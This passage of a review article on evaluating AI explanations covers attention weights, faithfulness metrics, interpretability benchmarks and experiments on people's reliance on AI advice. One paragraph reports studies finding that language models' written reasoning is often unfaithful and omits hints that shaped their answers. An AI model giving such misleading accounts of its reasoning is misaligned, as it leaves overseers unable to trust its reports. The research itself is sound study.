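L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

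Here D measures the difference between the two answers. In the example with units A and B, the questions are the columns of the table. If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers cannot use the data to choose between them and should report the whole set. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces random error but does not help researchers choose, as more runs of the first two columns would never separate A from B.

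The proposal also includes a test against random networks. Researchers apply the same method to B networks with random weights and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. In an experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the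 model assigns to words before further processing, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's final layers did better than random layers with the same embeddings.

Information can be present even when the test fails. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the test measures how much the trained layers add. If researchers randomise the embeddings too, it measures what training contributed as a whole.

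Some researchers believe that each network implements one true algorithm and may see no need for a statistical framework. According to the paper, they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Researchers who use the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but they must disclose the choice. All three experiments involve probes on small models, so they provide little evidence of how well the test would work for SAEs or for explanations of a large model's internal computation.

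### The dispute over attention weights

Attention gives each word in a text a weight before a model combines the words. Researchers often presented heavily weighted words as the reasons for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

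Jain and Wallace tested mainly BiLSTMs, an older type of language model that reads a text in both directions. On film reviews from the website IMDb, attention had an average rank correlation of only 0.37 with gradients, where 1 means identical rankings. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01, near the negative end of the scale. They concluded that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

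Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each review without changing the parts of the model that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention hardly mattered in some tasks. On news articles, a model with equal weights for every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so altering the weights there could show little about attention.

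They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. Such models existed, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To compare the two sets of weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. The scores below measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | IMDb reviews |
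|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were more useful than the alternatives for diabetes and film reviews, but not for anaemia. Attention therefore often identifies words that help with the task, but the test does not show that the original model relied on those words, because it measures their value to a different model.

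Jain and Wallace require a faithful explanation to rule out alternatives, so if two sets of weights give the same prediction, that counts against both. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept several explanations, as long as the weights come from a consistent model and carry useful information. The example with units A and B counts against Jain and Wallace's stricter notion, because finding an alternative route does not show that the model never used the original one. But a reader who sees "waste" highlighted will usually assume that the word caused the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests do not show that either.

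A BiLSTM adds to the difficulty by mixing information from neighbouring words, so the weight on "was" is a weight on a summary of the text around it. In a simpler model without this mixing, Jain and Wallace found that attention's correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Attention may therefore be a reasonable guide to the input in some models but not in others.

### Language models' written reasoning

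A language model's written reasoning is usually plausible because the model has learned to write like people giving reasons. According to *The Dead Salmons*, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that such reasoning is often unfaithful to the model's computation, since many explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, reports a similar finding. In the 2026 hint experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, a small model without special training greatly underestimated how often a hint affected its answer.

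Two kinds of test detect different faults in written reasoning. In one, a researcher changes a step and checks whether the answer changes to match. In the earlier pencil example, where the model subtracts 5 from 36 to get 31, she can change the 36 to 46 and let the model continue. An answer of 41 would show that the model uses the written step. An answer of 31 would suggest that it can reach the result another way, though it may have used the step before she changed it, as with units A and B.

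She can also add something to the question, such as a hint at the answer, and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. Reasoning can pass the first test and fail this one if every written step affects the answer but the model leaves out the hint that led it to choose those steps.

Some newer models carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of in words. These hidden steps are not automatically better explanations than written ones. *The Dead Salmons* cites 2026 work by Aswal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues as evidence that the hidden steps often do not cause the models' answers.

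### Rudin's dilemma

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons was that a perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce everything the model computes, making the original model unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is simpler than the reasoning it describes, so it loses information and will misrepresent that reasoning for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs, and decide whether that is enough.

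The dilemma holds for explanations that stand in for the model. If a short list of rules agrees with a lender's model for 95% of applicants, the other 5% receive reasons for a decision that the model did not make. They cannot tell which group they belong to, so an average faithfulness score is of little use to them.

But an explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. "Extra savings never lower the score" is true of the earlier loan model for every applicant, though it isn't enough to calculate a score. Likewise, "A alone is enough to produce the right output" is true of the two-unit network, though it doesn't mention B. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons*, an explanation much simpler than the network can have an average error of zero over the questions it is meant to answer. The second horn of Rudin's dilemma therefore applies only when an explanation is presented as covering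 the whole model, or when a reader takes it that way.

Explanations that make narrower claims are harder to tell apart, because there are fewer questions on which they can differ. "A alone" and "B alone" are both faithful accounts of what the network outputs when nobody interferes with it, but both are wrong when used to predict the effect of changing a unit.

Rudin's remedy avoids the dilemma if a person can follow the whole model, as with a doctor's scoring sheet. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a method described as "inherently interpretable" still needs checking, and give attention as an example. Their warning applies to models in which only one component is readable. With attention, anyone could read the weight on "waste", but not the computation that turned the weighted words into a prediction.

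## Why there is no common measure of explanation quality

Besides faithfulness, people may want an explanation to be short, quick to produce, or the same each time they ask for it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) calls such qualities properties and distinguishes them from metrics, the procedures that turn a property into a number. One property can have many metrics, and their results may not agree.

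### How two metrics for one property can disagree

Suppose two methods explain the scores of two nearly identical loan applicants. Method A attributes 51% of the first applicant's score to debt and 49% to income, and the reverse for the second. Method B attributes 90% to debt and 10% to income for the first applicant, and 60% and 40% for the second. A is more stable if stability means that the percentages change little, since they shift by 2 points under A and 30 under B, but B is more stable if it means that the top feature stays the same.

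Metrics of faithfulness can conflict in the same way. Suppose a model gives the film review "Dull, not recommended" a 0.90 probability of being negative. In one explanation the decisive word is "dull", and in another it is "not". Sufficiency measures how much this probability falls when a researcher keeps only the decisive word, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when she deletes that word, so higher is better.

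| | "dull" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only this word | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Output without this word | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

"Dull" wins on sufficiency because it suggests a bad review by itself. "Not" wins on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "Dull, recommended".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third metric, infidelity, can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a score. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form:

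faithfulness of e = A over comparisons ω of ℓ(ω)

Each comparison ω pairs the original input with an altered one. The rule ℓ determines which model response counts in favour of the explanation e, and A combines the results, usually by averaging. In the film example, the two metrics alter the review differently and treat a fall in the model's output in opposite ways, although researchers report both as measures of faithfulness.

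### What reviews of the metrics found

The largest inventory of metrics is *Unifying VXAI* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), where VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI. They reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a metric, or a variant of one, that needs no human participants. They sorted the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups.

They classified the groups by property, by type of explanation and by what the metric has to examine or alter. Their seven properties are brevity, plausibility, coverage (whether the method can explain every case), fidelity (their word for faithfulness), similar explanations for similar inputs, consistency across repeated runs, and efficiency. The five types of explanation are feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simple surrogate models and natural language. The table shows the third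 classification.

| What the metric uses | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and the input | Length of the explanation | 13 |
| The model's outputs or activations | Agreement between a surrogate model and the original | 13 |
| Altered inputs | Deletion tests | 7 |
| An altered model | Randomised weights | 6 |
| Data or a model with a known answer | Synthetic images | 2 |

Faithfulness has the most metrics, with 18 of the 41 groups measuring it directly and three measuring it partly. Two groups measure consistency across runs. Researchers had applied only two of the 41 groups to natural-language explanations, although Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 more could be adapted.

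The most popular group of metrics, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known answer. When human annotators provide that answer, the metric tends to measure plausibility, since a model may not reason as the annotators do. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine several scores into one. Dembinsky and colleagues did not run the metrics, so their classification shows which ones are meant to measure the same property, but not which ones give consistent results.

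Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of metrics published between 2021 and 2025, including this one, and identified five recurring faults:

- Researchers introduce metrics without saying which property they measure.
- They report results without the conditions under which those results hold.
- Few of them test how sensitive or stable a new metric is.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
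- Many metrics exist only as definitions, with no available code.

Their remedy is an evaluation card, a form that researchers would fill in whenever they propose a metric. They would state the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, the evidence that it works, the cases where it fails, and how an explanation method could score well without being any better. They would also state which metric should take priority if two conflict, and why.

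The paper includes a completed card for deletion AUC, a metric that removes features in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's falling confidence. According to the card, a method could exploit the metric and get a "high" score by selecting features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. But in the original metric, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, a smaller area is better, and the template has no field for whether high or low is good. The card would still help readers because it includes assumptions that papers often omit, but Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that it cannot settle which properties an explanation should have.

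### Metric toolkits

The early attempts at a common measure were software toolkits, which collect metrics so that researchers can run them in the same way. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 metrics from Quantus and 11 from OpenXAI, two such toolkits for feature attribution. If two research groups use the same toolkit with the same settings, they can compare their scores for a given metric, but they still have to decide which metric to trust.

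The choice of metric matters because metrics often disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared metrics on image models. Faithfulness metrics that remove pixels step by step and metrics that correlate attributions with outputs tended to rank explanation methods similarly, but metrics designed to correct their weaknesses gave notably different rankings. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, reports that the rankings from two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with those from the others.

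Agreement between metrics would not prove them right either, since they could share a fault. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) therefore proposes scoring the metrics themselves. The diagnosticity of a metric F is:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To calculate this, researchers need pairs of explanations whose correct order they already know. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) created such pairs in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by damaging explanations by known amounts, then checked which of six metrics detected the damage. The infidelity metric failed when they shuffled an explanation. Complexity and sparseness, which both measure simplicity, gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones.

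The infidelity result is more serious because that metric is supposed to measure faithfulness. A simplicity metric cannot be expected to detect errors, since an explanation that gives all the credit to one wrong feature is as simple as possible. Averaging simplicity with faithfulness is dangerous because damage that simplifies an explanation could then raise its total score.

### Synthetic ground truth

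Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data for which they can calculate the right explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods this way. They started from FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-generated birds with separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The true importance of part j is the change in the model's output f when someone removes that part from the image x:

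gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. Because this ground truth comes from the model's behaviour, it remains valid even if the model classifies birds badly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise several earlier tests on tabular data, including OpenXAI, for defining the ground truth independently of the model.

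They extended the design to three kinds of data. They made the birds into black silhouettes, then converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value fell by one step.

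The table gives the average overlap between each method's scores and the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
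| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, window version | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, region version | – | 0.386 | – |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none can be expected to be best for every task. The rankings also depend on how explanations are compared with the known answer, so researchers still have to decide which errors matter most. On silhouettes, LIME had the worst overlap but the best results on the other two metrics. One of these measures whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.932 on it, while the gradient scored 0.500, no better than chance. LIME scores whole segments of an image, so it assigned little importance to the background, but it often assigned importance to the wrong part of the bird.

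The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data follows largely from the definition of the truth, since the effect of changing a feature by 0.01 is close to what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead compared the input with a baseline of zero. The training labels depended on whether this sum exceeded 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

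When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.2, x₁ adds 0.5 to the sum compared with zero and x₂ adds about 0.08, so x₁ matters more. But the curve for x₁ is flat at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.004. The benchmark would therefore count x₂ as about 60 times more important. Both rankings are correct about the sum, but a method that ranks x₁ higher scores badly.

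Removing one part at a time can also hide redundancy, as in the deletion tests described earlier. If either the beak or the wings alone would be enough to identify a bird, the ground truth counts neither as important. Some of the poor scores may be due to the settings. KernelSHAP had only 25 samples for each silhouette, and for time series the researchers gave it a small set of comparison cases to save computation, which they say may have made its explanations worse.

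### Benchmarks for internal analysis

Researchers who study a network's internal computation have built their own benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks covering four tasks and five language models.

In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This rewards methods that find a small circuit that can perform the task, and removes the need to choose one size in advance. In the variable track, a method must find where a network represents a variable, such as an intermediate result. Researchers change the variable there and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

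Methods based on attribution, or on learning which components to switch off, did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which uses examples to learn where a chosen variable lies in the activations, did best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than individual neurons. This negative result is useful, but the comparison was uneven because only distributed alignment search learns to find the variable being tested.

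The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition, used the same benchmark. Entries that used non-linear methods made substantial gains on the variable track. However, Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear methods can score well on a similar test even with random networks, so a higher score could mean that a method found the variable more accurately or that it had more freedom to construct it. Running the same entries on random networks would help distinguish these two possibilities.

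*SAEBench* (2025) evaluates only SAEs, using eight kinds of test. Some measure properties of the SAE itself, such as how accurately it reproduces activations and whether another language model can describe its features. Others measure how well the features work for tasks such as removing knowledge from a model or stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge and a scientist who wants readable features can consult different results. A separate benchmark, AxBench, tests methods for steering a model.

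These benchmarks have more precise targets than the general toolkits, but they cover less. MIB cannot score a counterfactual explanation given to a loan applicant. It also requires researchers to know in advance which task or variable to look for, and when a large model does something unexpected, that may be what they are trying to find out.

### Why one score cannot serve every explanation

An earlier section argued that explanations with different targets have no common scale of correctness. The film review extends that argument to two explanations that have the same form and concern the same model's output for the same input. Shanklin and colleagues point out that highlighting a word does not specify what is being claimed about it. The highlight could mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the output. A metric can check either claim, but someone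 has to choose which one to check.

More careful measurement would not remove this conflict, because every number in the film example is already exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics are based on the same incomplete idea of faithfulness, completed in different ways. Their framework makes this conclusion easier to reach because it allows only metrics that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the internal computation would object that these metrics measure the wrong thing. This more basic disagreement makes a universal score even less likely.

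A universal score would also have to weigh different properties against one another. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes this problem for counterfactuals, which should make small changes, alter few features and lead to realistic cases. These aims can conflict. The loan applicant described earlier could gain approval in any of three ways:

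| Change | Distance, in standard deviations | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Income +$14,000 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Savings +$35,000 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Income +$5,700 and savings +$20,700 | 0.90 | 2 |

The change to income alone is worse than the change to savings alone because it is larger and alters just as many features. Neither of the remaining two options beats the other on both measures. Stefanowski and colleagues proposed generating counterfactuals with several methods and discarding any that another beats on at least one measure and matches or beats on the rest. If too many remain, they choose the one closest to an imaginary counterfactual that is best on every measure. The applicant does not have to state her preferences, but calculating closeness still requires putting the size of a change and the number of features it alters on a common scale, which means deciding how much one more feature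 matters.

Selbæk and Hammer come closer to a common measure by testing different methods on the same task. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves and measure how well the sum predicts the model's output for new cases. This lets them compare SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot a feature's average effect on the model's output. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, one of the plotting methods, when features were independent, but it did best on real data with dependent features.

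This is a common scale, but only for how well an explanation helps to reconstruct a model's predictions from separate feature effects. It cannot properly score an explanation of how two features interact, and Selbæk and Hammer say it does not measure what a person can understand. Anyone can define a single score and apply it widely, but by this argument no score would rank explanations correctly for every use.

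### Metrics validated for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that there will be no universal benchmark and propose validating automatic metrics for one task at a time. They treat the claim that stable or short explanations are better as a hypothesis that may hold only for some tasks. Researchers would first measure how well people perform a task with different explanations, then check whether a metric predicts their performance. If it does, they can use the metric to screen new methods for that task without repeating the human study each time.

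Suppose the task is to find leaked data in a training set. Developers would look for planted leaks using several explanation methods, and researchers would compare the developers' success with each method to that method's deletion score. They would need more than a few methods, because a useless metric would rank three methods in the right order one time in six by chance. With five methods, the chance falls to one in 120.

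The proposal would make scores more relevant to users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 35.3% of the practitioners they surveyed use quantitative metrics. They attribute this to a lack of proven relevance, though the survey did not establish that cause. The main drawbacks are the initial study and the need to repeat it when conditions change. A metric validated with developers may not work for doctors. It may also stop working once researchers design methods to score well on it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this concern about counterfactual methods that optimise the measures later used to judge them.

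Success at a task does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well at helping people decide when to trust the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does not fully solve the problem of tying explanations to a model's internals. A regulator who needs the actual reasons for a decision would have to test for faithfulness separately.

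Even a specific, regulated task can lack a single agreed metric. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues report that official guidance gives two example methods for choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the earlier loan example, comparing the applicant with a successful applicant instead of the average one changed the main reason from income to savings. The law rules out false reasons, but a lender that used one method could score poorly on a metric based on the other.

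### The comparison with deep learning

Explanation research might still advance before its theory, as deep learning did, but Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that only deep learning had benchmarks to show its progress. Their reply does not depend on a universal score, because deep learning never had one. Researchers measured progress in image recognition and translation separately, without a way to compare the two. Accuracy was useful because it was close to what people wanted. Someone who builds an image classifier wants correct labels, and the benchmark counts them. Nobody wants a good deletion score for its own sake, so a higher score is progress only if it comes with something else, such as finding more faults.

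Accuracy was also an imperfect measure of classifiers. Stefanowski compares the large number of new explanation methods to an earlier period in classifier research, when the statistician David Hand warned of an "illusion of progress". Benchmarks can therefore mislead even when the right answers are known, though researchers can at least use them to discover that a method has failed.

Mueller and colleagues say their results increase confidence that research on internal analysis has made real progress, which suggests that one part of the field can now measure its progress. This is only a limited exception, because Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research aimed mainly at scientific understanding from their criticism. Mueller and colleagues also had to define what counts as finding a circuit or a variable before MIB could rank any methods. For methods meant to help users, the nearest equivalent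 to an accuracy benchmark would be to compare people who have the explanation with people who don't on a task with a checkable result, such as finding a planted fault.

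## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do:

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. Radiologists might diagnose scans with and without saliency maps while researchers count the errors.
- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. In a common version, the simulatability test, they read an explanation and try to predict the model's output.
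- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as a deletion score.

Each level takes fewer resources than the one before, but results from the simpler studies are useful only if they predict what would happen with experts. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that simulatability tests poorly predict success in real tasks. A likely reason is that these tests measure whether people can predict the model's output, while someone making a real decision needs to know whether the output is right. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) also reports that realistic studies can give very different results from simplified ones.

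### The comparison a study needs

To find out what an explanation adds to a decision, researchers need to separate its effect from that of the accompanying prediction. The invented numbers below show how often loan officers might correctly judge whether an applicant will repay.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 65% |
| Model alone | 80% |
| Officers who see the prediction | 77% |
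| Officers who see the prediction and an explanation | 78% |

If researchers compared only the officers who worked alone with those who had both the prediction and the explanation, they would credit the explanation with a gain of 13 points, although 12 of them came from the prediction. If they didn't test the model alone, they would miss that it did better than the officers who had both kinds of help. If they didn't test the officers alone, they could not tell whether the prediction helped.

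A study may also find no benefit because the task leaves little room for one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating that room before running an experiment:

Δ = R(case) − R(none)

R(none) is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is, and R(case) is her average score when she also uses everything known about each case. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a chest X-ray and other patient data. She scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds none and 0.5 for not ordering one. They estimated Δ at 0.12, about a quarter of the score without case information.

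They also prove that an explanation cannot raise the ideal decision-maker's score if she already has the case and the prediction, because the explanation method uses only those two things. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook information or cannot process all of it. Researchers have to measure whether a particular explanation fixes that problem.

### Averages over many studies

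The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People given a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They outperformed people given only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would be less than one percentage point.

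Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The average gain over the prediction alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Only four studies had a high risk, but without them the overall gain fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. The gains from feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

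*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful re-analysis of 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. That review had found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Some participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten of the studies. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they had both, it performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

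Feedback could plausibly make this difference, because people who learn the outcomes can find out which kinds of explanation go with wrong predictions. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 of the 370 results in the review, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

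### Experiments in which explanations did not raise accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether someone in census data earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

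The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the effect on accuracy follows from a simple formula:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

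If 70% of an AI's predictions are right and explanations make people five percentage points more likely to follow any prediction, right or wrong, people's accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Marusich and colleagues could easily have missed a gain that small, since each version of the experiment had 80 people making 20 decisions each. They also had no group without AI, so they could measure the effect of adding explanations but not the effect of the predictions themselves.

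The participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, the condition that Berger and colleagues consider favourable. Even so, fewer than a third of each group were more accurate than the AI. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, but the result counts against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately within each decision. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely moved after the prediction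 but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups and chose puzzles so that the AI was right on 60% of them. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no significant differences between people who saw only the AI's prediction and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each answer.

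### When explanations helped

The same researchers found a large benefit when they replaced the puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They assigned 80 people to four groups. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on 60% of the questions.

| What people saw | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
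| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations became better at using its right answers and correcting its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

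Cohen and colleagues conclude that the form of support should suit the task. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Checking a written description of a visual pattern is harder because she has to translate it back into shapes. The experiments did not test this account, and they differed in more than the task. The written explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better explanations may account for some of the gain. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because of a copying error. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

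Telling people when a system is likely to fail may help more than telling them why it gave an answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people without AI classified 78.0% of cases correctly, and those who saw only the AI's decision classified 79.0% correctly. Accuracy was 82.5% among those who also saw information about the AI's confidence, and 81.5% among those who also saw the AI's assessment of its own strengths and weaknesses. Both groups did significantly better than people without AI, but that comparison includes the effect of seeing the AI's decision.

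### Earlier warnings about over-reliance

Researchers had seen explanations encourage over-reliance even before language models began writing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues paired participants with AI systems about as accurate as they were, so each had a chance to correct the other. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

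In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But showing people a model's workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Interpretable models can therefore cause the same problem as post-hoc explanations.

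*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) studied data scientists who used SHAP and a tool for displaying interpretable models. Despite their technical training, many trusted the output too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### What counts as appropriate reliance

Following an AI system more often is an improvement only when the system is right. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following the AI when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong. One way to measure this is to have people answer before they see the AI's prediction and again afterward. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Somebody who always follows the AI scores 100% on the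 first measure and 0% on the second.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance, and the gain from the first cancelled out the loss from the second. Combining the measures into one score requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. In cancer screening, overruling a correct warning may lead to a death, while accepting a false one may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

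Both measures also judge decisions by how they turned out. Suppose a model is right about 95% of scans of a certain type, and a doctor has no other information about the patient. Following the model is her best choice, but if this scan is among the other 5%, her decision counts as over-reliance. A fairer standard is the choice that the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework would make with the information available. To use it, researchers need to know the probabilities and put a value on each outcome.

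Cohen and colleagues' measure of error correction counts participants as having failed if they rightly reject the AI's answer but then pick another wrong one. On the visual puzzles, which people rarely solved alone, a low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the puzzles more than misplaced trust.

### The case against plausibility as a goal

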